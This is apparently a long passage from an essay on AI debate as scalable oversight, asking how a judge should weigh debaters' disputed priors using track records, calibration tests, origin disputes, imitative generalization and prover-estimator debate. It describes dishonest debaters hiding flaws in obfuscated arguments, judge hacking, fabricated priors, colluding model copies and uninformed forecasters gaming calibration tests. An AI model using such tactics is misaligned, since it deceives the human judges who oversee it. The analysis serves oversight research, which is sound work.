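The share of B's 20% forecasts that come true may vary much less between classes than the base rates do. The base rates of 2% and 20% differ tenfold because they ignore everything about a system except its class, whereas B's forecasts already take account of whatever B knows about the classes. If the share were 18% for established software and 23% for first-of-a-kind software, the probability of failure after the fault would be 52% or 60%. The judge would reach the same verdict either way, so the classification could be left unsettled. With the 34% and 6% in the table, the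 results are 72% and 24%, and the verdict still depends on the classification. The judge can find out which situation applies by sorting and scoring B's old forecasts, but can't determine which class the software belongs to by counting failures.

The judge's purpose can also help determine the class. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability, even the one in six for a fair die, depends on a method that ignores most of the facts of a situation. On this account, a set of probabilities is useful if they add up to the number of events that happen. When every event matters equally, a decision-maker can use that sum to predict the total gain or loss without knowing which events will occur.

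B's 100 software forecasts add up to 20, the number of events that happened. If each event causes one unit of loss, B's forecasts imply exactly the right total loss. If an event causes ten units of loss for first-of-a-kind software and one for other software, B's forecasts imply a total of 110 units, while the actual total is 47. A judge who rules on many such launches therefore has a practical reason to check first-of-a-kind software separately. That reason is weaker for a judge who will make only one decision, because the argument is about losses over a series of decisions.

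### Calibration in many classes at once

The judge could avoid choosing a class if B were well calibrated in every class that either debater might reasonably propose. Computer scientists call a forecaster multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every class on a given list, including classes that overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. For example, a lender might give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which could be right on average but unfair to members who were likely to repay.

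To calibrate forecasts within each class, a developer looks for a class in which the average forecast differs from the frequency of the event, shifts the forecasts in that class to match, and repeats. Moving B's 20% forecasts to 34% for established software and to 6% for first-of-a-kind software would improve their average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.14. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* explains that the process must end because each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero.

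The number of examples needed for checking depends much more on the size of the smallest class than on the number of classes. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, which they go on to improve, squaring the number of classes only doubles the number of examples needed, while halving the size of the smallest class multiplies that number by 64. First-of-a-kind systems are likely to be a small class.

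A debater can also search for a class with a bad record after the outcomes are known, and may find one by chance. If B's 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, three or fewer events out of 50 would happen about 0.6% of the time. But if A searched a hundred separate classes of 50 forecasts, the chance of finding at least one such result would be about 43%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem for an auditor who finds a group that did better than predicted but cannot tell whether the forecaster was lazy or the group was lucky. They require calibration only on classes the forecaster could have identified from the available data. In a debate, A and B could list their classes before either sees the scores.

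Two forecasters can both pass on the same list and still disagree about many cases. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed how to use the disagreement as a test. Suppose debaters A and B each forecast thousands of launches, and the judge collects those to which A gives 2% and B gives 20%. Whatever share of these launches failed, it is at least nine percentage points away from one of the two figures, so at least one debater is wrong about this class. The judge corrects that debater's forecasts and repeats the test until the two seldom disagree. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* estimates that about 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models within five points of each other on 95% of cases. Hospitals and insurers may have that much data, but nobody has it on first-of-a-kind software. The corrections also stop once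 the models agree, even if both are wrong.

Roth and colleagues consider what to tell Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can say nothing about his true probability, only that people in his position are few enough that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is less reassuring in debate, where a judge is asked to settle a prior because the debaters disagree about it. Cases like Kasey's could therefore be rare among all forecasts and still be most of the cases the judge has to decide.

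Multicalibration cannot settle such a case. In a class of 100 questions, changing one forecast from 2% to 20% moves the average forecast by only 0.18 percentage points, so B could give either figure for the software and remain well calibrated in every large class. The software may also fall outside every tested class, in which case multicalibration guarantees nothing about it and the judge needs other evidence that B's skill extends to new kinds of question.

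## The case for settling priors by argument instead

A judge who adopts B's prior of 20% because of B's record is trusting B on the point that decides the case. Debate was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman described the hope that every answer people rely on can be traced back to something a human fully understood, without "deferring much to the model itself". On this view, a judge who cannot assess a prior should ask for better arguments about it and ignore the debaters' records.

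The worry is that a debater who cites its record leaves its opponent little to challenge. If B says that first-of-a-kind systems fail 20% of the time, A can check B's list for miscounts. If B says that its past forecasts were accurate, A may find nothing to refute, because that can be true even if B made up the 20% for this debate. The judge is then in much the same position as someone questioning a single adviser, which researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Where the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Those experiments did not test track records, so they support the worry only by analogy.

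### Arguing about where the priors came from

Debaters can argue about where their priors came from. Suppose a woman is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that an experimenter gave her this conviction by adjusting her brain. She should presumably drop it. The economist Robin Hanson used cases like this in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) to argue that the origin of a prior affects whether it is reasonable to keep it.

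Standard models of Bayesian reasoning cannot express this thought, because they treat everybody's prior as known from the start. Hanson added an earlier stage at which an agent does not yet know which priors it and the others will receive. The agent's probabilities at that stage are its pre-prior. Hanson then required the two stages to fit together:

pre-prior probability of an event, given who received which prior = the agent's own prior probability of the event

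The condition is demanding when applied to the software. Given that A receives 2% and B receives 20%, A's pre-prior must put the chance of failure at 2%. Given that they receive each other's figures, it must put the chance at 20%. A must therefore believe that the software is ten times as likely to fail when A has the higher figure, and that B's prior adds no information once A's own is known. B must believe the same about its own prior. If A instead thinks that the swap provides no information about the software, the two probabilities must be equal, so A and B must have the same prior.

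Hanson uses optimism as an example. If genes influence optimism, a child is no more likely to inherit the optimistic gene when there is good reason for optimism, and one sibling's genes are no better a guide to the truth than another's. Siblings who accept this explanation of their temperaments cannot rationally let their genetic differences make their priors differ.

AI systems have origins that people can inspect. If A and B disagree only because they saw their training data in different random orders, neither has grounds for preferring its own figure. If B's training data included thousands of incident reports that A never saw, B has a good argument for its figure, although Hanson would count this as a difference in information rather than in priors. A developer could check the training logs to see which explanation is right, but there are no such logs of how a person's hunches formed.

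The two debaters may also be copies of one model. They would then share an origin, so neither could dispute the other's, and at least one of the two figures would not be the model's own estimate. B needs a prior above one in six to win, because with a lower prior, failure is still less likely than not after the fault. B may have arrived at 20% for that reason alone. The model's track record would belong equally to A and B, so it could not favor either.

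In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post written twelve years after the paper, Hanson explained why a lasting disagreement is suspicious. If two ideal reasoners share a prior and one warns the other that its next estimate will be too high, the other takes the warning into account, and the first can no longer predict the direction of the error. Debaters do not respond to each other's warnings this way, because the rules reward them for continuing to disagree.

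Hanson's argument gives A and B a reason to agree but doesn't determine which number they should agree on. It also allows their pre-priors to differ, so a dispute about the origins of their priors could last as long as the dispute about the software. Every belief has some accident in its history, so a reasoner who gave up beliefs for that reason would have none left. The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* judges the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

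The argument still allows a track record to count. Hanson holds that people have grounds to think their own beliefs more accurate than other people's only if they have grounds to think that the process behind their prior tracks the truth better. A record can provide those grounds. In B's invented record, the events that B gave 70% happened seven times as often as those it gave 10%. A forecaster who said 26% every time would be just as well calibrated, but its forecasts would not separate likely events from unlikely ones. An origin dispute therefore depends less on calibration than on discrimination, which is how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A could answer with the training logs, or with reasons to think that B's usual process did not produce this 20%.

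### Replacing the debater's prior with a readable one

Barnes and Christiano's proposal, imitative generalization, would take the prior from people and only the data from the machine. When a neural network is trained on photographs of huskies on snow, it may learn to identify huskies by white pixels if that rule is easier to fit, and the mistake stays hidden until the network is shown a husky on grass. People have the better prior here, but they cannot study millions of photographs.

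*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* therefore describes a search for a set of instructions, called z, that makes this sum as large as possible:

log(human prior for z) + the sum, over all examples, of log(human probability of the correct label, given z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well people following them would predict the known labels. The two husky rules do equally well on the second term, so the first decides between them. People would judge only a sample, typically by saying which of two options is more likely, and a model would learn to imitate their judgments. Once the search has found the best z, people use it to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to label the rest as they would. The networks only imitate people on cases of a kind they have already seen, while people decide how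 to generalize from photographs with snow to photographs with grass.

The same method could apply to forecasts. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review from 2022, quotes Christiano's suggestion that z might be a few pages of forecasting models, background assumptions and guesses at important quantities. The examples could then be resolved questions, which also make up a track record. But the judge would use them to choose assumptions that anyone can read and attack, rather than to decide whether to trust B.

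Suppose debater A is instructed to give every replacement system a 2% chance of failure, and debater B to give every new design a 20% chance. The judge initially finds A's rule ten times as plausible as B's. The debaters then find five past launches that were both replacements and new designs, one of which failed. That result is 4.4 times as likely under B's rule, so A's rule is still 2.25 times as plausible. If they had found 20 such launches with four failures, the result would be about 390 times as likely under B's rule, which would then be 39 times as plausible as A's. The judge's first impression therefore decides the dispute when there are only a few relevant cases, though enough cases can outweigh it.

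The prior also depends on whether the judge discards the losing rule. After the five launches, the leading rule alone gives a prior of 2%, while averaging the two rules by weight gives 7.5%. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Christiano wanted z to represent a full range of hypotheses, although the procedure as described seems to pick a single best one.

The hardest part is writing z in a form that people can read. Even for dog breeds, showing examples may work much better than describing what to look for. A blind person with only written instructions would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel. Nobody knows how to put a model's knowledge of protein folding into words. A very long text would also be hard to search for and slow to read.

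Barnes considered letting z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain neuron detects dogs' ears. People could run the network without following every calculation and still catch some bad rules. They would reject the network as implausible if its snow detector activated its husky detector with no contribution from the ears, tail or coat. It remains unclear whether such notes could convey everything a network has learned.

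Christiano later thought that z would have to resemble the structure of the original network, and Geoffrey Irving, another of debate's inventors, thought it would probably end up as the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A judge who asked B for its reasons would then receive something close to B itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also quotes Barnes, who admitted in 2021 that she and her colleagues had no approach in mind that seemed likely to work, only what looked like the right direction.

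Even a readable z could mislead, because the search favors whatever people find plausible. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases, a failure known as judge hacking. A powerful search might find instructions that appeal to those biases and happen to fit the past.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even if B can put its reasons into words, a debate about them may fail to settle the prior, because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano explained how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends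 that sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has a stock of false claims to argue from, and it doesn't need to know which claims are false.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano expanded some honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 steps when less than half of it was expanded. The debaters' probabilities for the final steps differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

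Small differences like these compound. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps all being true, it holds 74% of the time when each step is 99% likely, but only 29% of the time when each is 96% likely. A judge therefore has to be able to distinguish 96% from 99% to know whether to accept the conclusion.

Suppose B argues in 30 steps that the software resembles earlier first-of-a-kind systems, and A replies that one of the steps is probably wrong but cannot say which. The judge would like to know how often such arguments are flawed when nobody has found the flaw. That base rate is a second prior, raised by the attempt to settle the first by argument, and A and B can disagree about it as they did about the software.

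### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes which debater has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them. The prover wins points by showing that a probability is wrong.

Suppose the prover claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, but finding the factor could take longer than either has. Under older rules, the estimator would have to pick the bad range. Here, it can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover must pick a range and say whether its estimate is too high or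 too low, but it can only guess. Nine times out of ten, the range contains no factor and the estimator is off by 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01.

A full debate begins when the prover answers a yes-or-no question and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if its answer matches a yes or no drawn at random, with yes having that probability. The prover then says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into sub-claims. The estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims imply a new probability for the question. If the estimator began with 60% and the new figure is 80%, a prover who said "too low" gains, on average, 0.2 times the round's weight, and the estimator loses the same amount.

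The prover then chooses a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the procedure on it. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the human's answer replaces the estimator's new probability. Later rounds carry more weight so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator contradicts itself or the human.

The protocol works only for arguments that can survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown ρ-stable if the following always holds:

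chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one sub-claim is wrong

If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong in a chain of 30 necessary steps, each step has only a one-in-30 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 30. In Li and colleagues' example about the majority of published papers, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail.

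By the main theorem, an honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable breakdown with d levels can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. The theorem also implies that, against any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. For example, if ρ is 4 and the breakdown has three levels, an honest prover can get at least 1/256, while an estimator can hold a prover that is right half the time to about 1/512. Training that reaches the game's equilibrium should therefore produce a prover that almost always answers correctly. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

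Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator exists and doesn't need much more computing power than the prover, provided that each claim has only a few parts. Their bound grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim in a round. But the proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The guarantee also applies only to average payoffs over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about any particular one.

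### A prior with no parts to check

Suppose B is the prover and claims that the software will probably fail. B can split this into the claims that the prior probability of failure is above one in six and that the fault is five times as likely in software that will fail as in software that won't. A accepts the second. If B can split the first into statements about the software's design and how similar systems performed, the debate can continue over those statements. But if B's sense of the prior comes from many examples that it can no longer list, the claim goes straight to the human.

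The protocol then rewards the debaters according to the human's answer. The estimator does best by predicting what the human will say, whether or not the human knows anything about software failures. If the human thinks replacements rarely fail, an estimator with a better-informed view loses points by reporting it. This training would teach the estimator the judge's prior, which doesn't help a judge who lacks a good one.

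Even when the prior can be broken into parts, the argument may be too sensitive to its exact value. A prior of 16% gives a 49% chance of failure after the fault, and a prior of 17% gives 51%. The stability requirement is meant to exclude arguments that depend so precisely on uncertain inputs. A prover with only unstable breakdowns will on average lose the reward even when its answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, but someone must still decide whether to launch the software.

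Repeated sampling can settle some disputed probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes an earlier protocol in which one debater states a probability and, if the other objects, the judge draws many samples to check it. When errors in the individual steps change the final probability by no more than their own size, the judge must detect an error of one-sixth of a percentage point, which takes at least about 20 million samples. That may be possible when the probability describes how often a source answers yes, because the judge can keep asking. The software's first year happens only once, so the judge can't sample it repeatedly, and asking a person about it many times would measure only how much that person's opinion varies.

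Holland and colleagues also show that argument does not remove the need for trust. In their model, a debater shades its probabilities by too little to affect its chance of winning, but with each round its messages reveal more about a hidden hypothesis that is not under debate. More generally, a debater can choose which true claims to present, and in what order. A judge who ignores forecasting records still depends on A and B to mention the right reference classes.

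### What refusing records would cost

Barnes and Christiano themselves believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check. If so, supervisors would have to find either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws or grounds for trusting what models have learned from data.

Christiano had already considered the second option in his 2019 post *Towards formalizing universality*. He imagined a program that somebody finds by trial and error and keeps because it predicts well. The program fills in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule, and the number in the top left corner is its forecast of whether the stock market will rise. Christiano did not expect every good method to have a clean, understandable argument in its favor. A sufficiently capable reasoner would have to infer from the program's success that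 its forecasts are good, and he thought this inference relatively easy. The hard part is working out what the other numbers in the table mean and whether to trust them.

A judge who refuses all records ignores them even in the easy case, where B's 20% comes from the same process as its tested forecasts. This discards knowledge that has already been checked against outcomes and that no argument in the debate can replace. The record supports the 20% much less if that number is more like one of the others in the table.

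An argument for a method can sometimes replace a track record. Christiano's example is an automated mathematician that looks for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker. People would trust its results after only modest testing because of how it works. B has no comparable explanation of why its forecasts should be right, so it has to rely more on its forecasting record.

Those outcomes are much easier to debate than the prior. Suppose B claims that more than one in ten of its forty 20% forecasts came true. This claim consists of forty statements about past events, and B says that eight of the events happened. If the claim is false, at most four did, so at least half of B's eight successes are wrong and A has at least an even chance of finding an error by checking one at random. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' terms, ρ is 2, so the claim is more stable than the one about published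 papers. The judge can therefore insist on arguments about the record instead of trusting B's account of it. Applying the record to this piece of software still requires an inference about B, which a correct count of past successes does not establish.

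## Whether good calibration requires knowledge

Even if A checks every outcome in B's record and finds no miscounts, A may learn little from it about what B knows. Tang's rain forecaster was calibrated while knowing only a base rate. A good Brier score is harder to get with only a base rate, and splitting the score into its parts shows why.

### The parts of a Brier score

Suppose forecasters X and Y answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen. X says 30% every time. Y says 90% on 20 questions, where 18 of the events happen, and 15% on the other 80, where 12 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but X's Brier score is 0.21 and Y's is 0.12.

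The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that accounts for the gap:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

The first two terms are calculated by sorting the questions into groups by the probability the forecaster gave. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, averaged over all questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between the group's share and the share for all questions, averaged the same way. Y's discrimination is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.15², or 0.09. Base uncertainty is the share of all events that happened times the share that did not, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

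| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Y | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| B, on its own 100 questions | 0 | 0.050 | 0.192 | 0.142 |

B's forecasts show some discrimination, but about three-quarters of it comes from the 20 questions to which B gave 70%. The forty 20% forecasts, which are the most relevant to the software under reliabilism, account for only 3% of it. B's Brier score on those forty questions is 0.160, and a forecaster who knew only the overall rate of 26% would have scored 0.164. These forty forecasts show that events to which B gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, but they hardly show that B can tell which events are that likely.

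A forecaster can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of research on testing forecasters, gives an example in which dry and rainy days alternate. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day and is calibrated. Another gives 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy one. The second is miscalibrated, since it always rains after a forecast of 90%, but has a better Brier score (0.01 against 0.25).

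A judge who notices the pattern can read the second forecaster's 90% as 100%, but no such correction would make the constant 50% useful. Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) describes a procedure that makes these corrections as the forecasts come in. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) explains that the procedure is guaranteed to beat any other forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error. The procedure needs no knowledge of the subject, so an outsider can add good calibration, but the forecaster has to supply the discrimination.

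Comparing scores on different questions is risky because the questions may differ in base uncertainty. If five events in a hundred happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than Y, without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. A debater with a record on such questions could look much more skilled than an opponent who answered harder ones.

Discrimination proves that a forecaster knows something, but it doesn't show what the forecaster knows. Y's 20 confident forecasts might all concern incumbents in safe seats, and the other 80 might concern their challengers and other long shots. Y would then need to know only two base rates and how to recognize which one applied. B's record supports its prior for the software only if B has distinguished riskier launches from safer ones, and B could have earned its score without doing so.

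### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

B might assure the judge that it expects to remain well calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) shows why this assurance should not persuade the judge. A forecaster that predicts tomorrow's weather each day, knows how all its earlier forecasts turned out, and always obeys the laws of probability must be certain that its forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run. It must be equally certain of this for any endless selection of days, such as those that follow rain, as long as someone decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather.

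The theorem holds for any prior that obeys the laws of probability. If A and B both forecast from such priors, each would be certain of its own long-run calibration, even though one starts from 2% and the other from 20%. The judge therefore cannot use their certainty to choose between them.

Dawid considered this a difficulty for Bayesian theory. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster names a temperature each day that tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, but the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. The forecaster must attribute this to chance, however long the run lasts. Most people would correct their future forecasts, but doing so would break the rules the forecaster set out to follow. Dawid observed that no realistic forecaster would have so much faith in its own calibration.

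A prior calibrated on every possible sequence of weather would have removed the conflict, but Dawid doubted that one existed. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast, so that it is 70% after a forecast of 20% and 30% after a forecast of 70%. With a suitable rule for every other forecast, any forecaster who states one definite probability each time will be miscalibrated. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens the result by proving that the sequences on which a given forecasting system is calibrated are rare in a topological sense.

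### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

The forecaster in Oakes's example loses because Nature can work out each forecast in advance. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), let the forecaster choose among several probabilities at random. Nature may know the method and everything that has happened so far, but not the result of today's draw. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can then become calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about the weather. Hart recalls that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the first technical report.

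In 1995 Hart found a short proof in which forecasting is a game of fixed length between a forecaster and a rainmaker, who decides each day whether it rains and may use a lottery to decide. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's plan could easily be calibrated by working out each day's chance of rain and announcing it, rounded to the nearest ten percent. On days with a 70% forecast, the real chance would be between 65% and 75%, so over enough of those days it would rain about that often.

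So the forecaster has a good reply to every plan. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomize. It implies that a player with a good reply to each of the opponent's plans also has one randomized strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can play that strategy without knowing the opponent's plan. This inference is valid only because the game is finite and the players can randomize. Hart points out that it looks like a fallacy, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children.

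The proof shows that a strategy exists without producing one. Other researchers have constructed strategies, often by hedging between neighboring forecasts. Suppose that on the days when the forecaster said 30%, there have been three more rainy days than that figure implied, and on the days when it said 40%, there have been three fewer. The biases add up to six days. For tomorrow, the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 30% and 40%, with these effects on the total:

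| Tomorrow's weather | Total bias if the coin picks 30% | Total bias if it picks 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 6.7 | 5.4 | 6.05 |
| No rain | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.05 |

The expected bias grows by only 0.05 of a day whatever the weather, which is no more than the error from rounding forecasts to the nearest ten percent. The forecaster can find such a pair because a forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so the forecasts must switch from too low to too high somewhere in between. The forecaster also needs little randomness. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a method that calculates a definite forecast and randomizes only when rounding it to a nearby value.

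Hart's proof also shows that after N³ forecasts, the strategy's expected gap between forecasts and frequencies is at most 1/N. The expected gap is therefore at most ten percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and at most five after 8,000. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) improves on this rate for very long sequences.

Finer tests of calibration can catch crude methods. In the survey, Foster and Vohra consider weather that alternates between two dry days and two rainy ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately, but it always rains after two dry days. A judge could look for patterns like this one, much as multicalibration checks many classes at once. However, Foster and Vohra report that a randomizing forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could carry out.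 By some distant date, its past forecasts will have matched what happened. But the judge needs B's next forecast, and nothing guarantees that such a forecaster's next forecasts will be right.

### Beyond calibration tests

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and almost never fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass such a test almost as reliably, whatever happens.

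The reason is easiest to see in a test that lasts one day. Any forecast might be the true probability, so a test that must not fail a forecaster who reports the truth has to pass almost everybody. For longer tests, suppose the weather were drawn by a lottery that the forecaster knew. The forecaster could then report the true probabilities, and the test would have to pass it. Since the forecaster has a good strategy for every such lottery, the minimax argument again shows that it has one strategy that works without knowing how the weather will be chosen.

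*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of a forecaster that can pass a test without having learned anything. The tester compares the forecaster with a benchmark and passes it if its forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster picks one set at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the rest in proportion to the benchmark's probabilities. Every other set is then slightly more likely under its forecasts than under the benchmark, so the forecaster fails only if the set it ruled out occurs, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Because it wins by a tiny margin, a cautious tester would want to know the margin as well as the winner.

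Keeping the test secret doesn't help by itself. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests, and if each of those would pass a forecaster who knows the truth, so would the lottery. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that some tests resist manipulation, but these tests rely on what the expert would have predicted if events had gone differently. A human expert can hardly supply all those predictions. A developer could in principle collect them by running B on invented histories, although Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant forecaster may take extremely long to fail such a test.

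Limited computing power also makes some tests harder to manipulate. The survey describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is thought to be very hard. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be skeptical when a forecaster passes a test vastly simpler than itself. This gives a reason to be skeptical of B's calibration record, since B is a large AI system and anyone can work out a calibration table by hand.

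The tester's remaining option is to assume something about the world. Pomatto shows that if the true probabilities must come from a suitably limited set, a test can separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. The best such test compares the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who starts from a vague prior over that set. To use it here, the judge would need a sound view of which patterns of software failure are possible, but the debate began because the judge lacked one.

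These results affect how much the record should change the judge's trust in B. In the earlier calculation, a reliable forecaster was four times as likely as an unreliable one to produce a record as good as B's. If the judge is relying only on B's calibration, and an unreliable debater could have produced the same calibration, that ratio should be close to one. With a ratio of one, the judge's trust in B stays at 50%, and the probability of failure after the fault is 38% instead of 49.5%.

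### Testing forecasters against each other

In 2008, two teams independently found that a judge can do much better with two forecasters than with one. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposed sorting events by both forecasts at once, a method called cross-calibration. Two forecasters who keep disagreeing by a clear margin cannot both pass this test, so Feinberg and Stewart used it to identify forecasters who only pretend to have knowledge. Roth and colleagues later used similar groupings to correct forecasts instead.

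"Testing Multiple Forecasters" (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proves that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass its cross-calibration test, whatever rival forecasters do. A forecaster who doesn't know them fails for all but a small set of possible true probabilities. "Small" is meant in a topological sense, and such a set can still be probable.

In *Comparative testing of experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compare two forecasters by likelihood. The judge multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, and the one with the larger product wins. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the other is unlikely to win unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. That number is the same whatever strategy the uninformed forecaster uses. Feinberg and Stewart's test also works in finite time,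 but it has no single limit that covers every strategy.

Comparing a forecaster with an informed rival can reveal ignorance that testing the forecaster alone would miss. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it rains in a city on 80% of days or on 20%. A forecaster who doesn't know the result can start with 50%, which is exactly right averaged over both outcomes of the toss, so a test of that forecaster alone gives no reason to reject the forecast. A rival who knows the result starts with 80% or 20% and predicts more accurately until the first forecaster has learned which rate applies.

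The likelihood test could quickly distinguish between A and B. On launches to which A gives 2% and B gives 20%, about 15 cases would typically favor B by 100 to 1 if B were right, and about 30 would favor A by as much if A were right. If A gave 18% instead and B were right, it would take about 3,500 cases to favor B by that much. Questions on which the debaters agree provide no evidence about which of them is better, so even two long records may contain very little.

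The test assumes that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Suppose neither does and 9% of such launches fail. The likelihood test will favor B in the long run, because it penalizes A heavily for each failure that A called very unlikely. The Brier score will favor A, whose figure is closer to 9%. A prior of 9% becomes 33% after the fault, so A's answer to the judge's question is right. A judge who used the likelihood test and adopted the winner's prior would therefore reach the wrong verdict.

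Foster and Vohra's survey cites a further result by Olszewski and Sandroni about a test that must pick out a forecaster who knows the truth. If none of the forecasters knows it, they can all still pass, even without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their own test that prevents this for most sequences of events, but it also fails some forecasters who do know the truth. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) considers tests that may decline to name a winner, which seems sensible for a judge who suspects that both debaters are guessing.

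The strict version also requires the forecasters to randomize independently. Feinberg and Stewart note that forecasters who can coordinate their random choices can act as one forecaster and pass together. Two copies of a model may find this easy, since each can predict the other's forecasts. Even without coordination, a single uninformed forecaster can pass if it knows its uninformed rivals' strategies. Comparing A and B is therefore most informative when they come from different developers and commit to their forecasts on the same questions before seeing each other's answers.

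### A record of a hundred questions

The theorems cover the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the weather to make the forecaster miscalibrated, but nobody arranges elections or software failures to spoil B's calibration. The guarantee is also weak for a record as short as B's. By Hart's formula, 100 forecasts guarantee only that the average gap is at most 25 percentage points, whereas B's gap is zero. Hedging also requires learning outcomes along the way, so B could not have used it if it had to answer all hundred questions before any of them resolved.

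B could still have become calibrated in a much simpler way. Dawid discusses a forecaster who adds one to the number of events so far, adds two to the number of questions, and announces the first figure divided by the second. After 29 events in 98 questions, this forecaster says 30%. It becomes calibrated whenever the frequency of events settles down, without a lottery or any understanding of the subject. On ordinary questions, this is a more realistic worry than a minimax strategy. Such a forecaster is easy to detect with Murphy's formula, because it keeps announcing roughly the same number and so has almost no discrimination.

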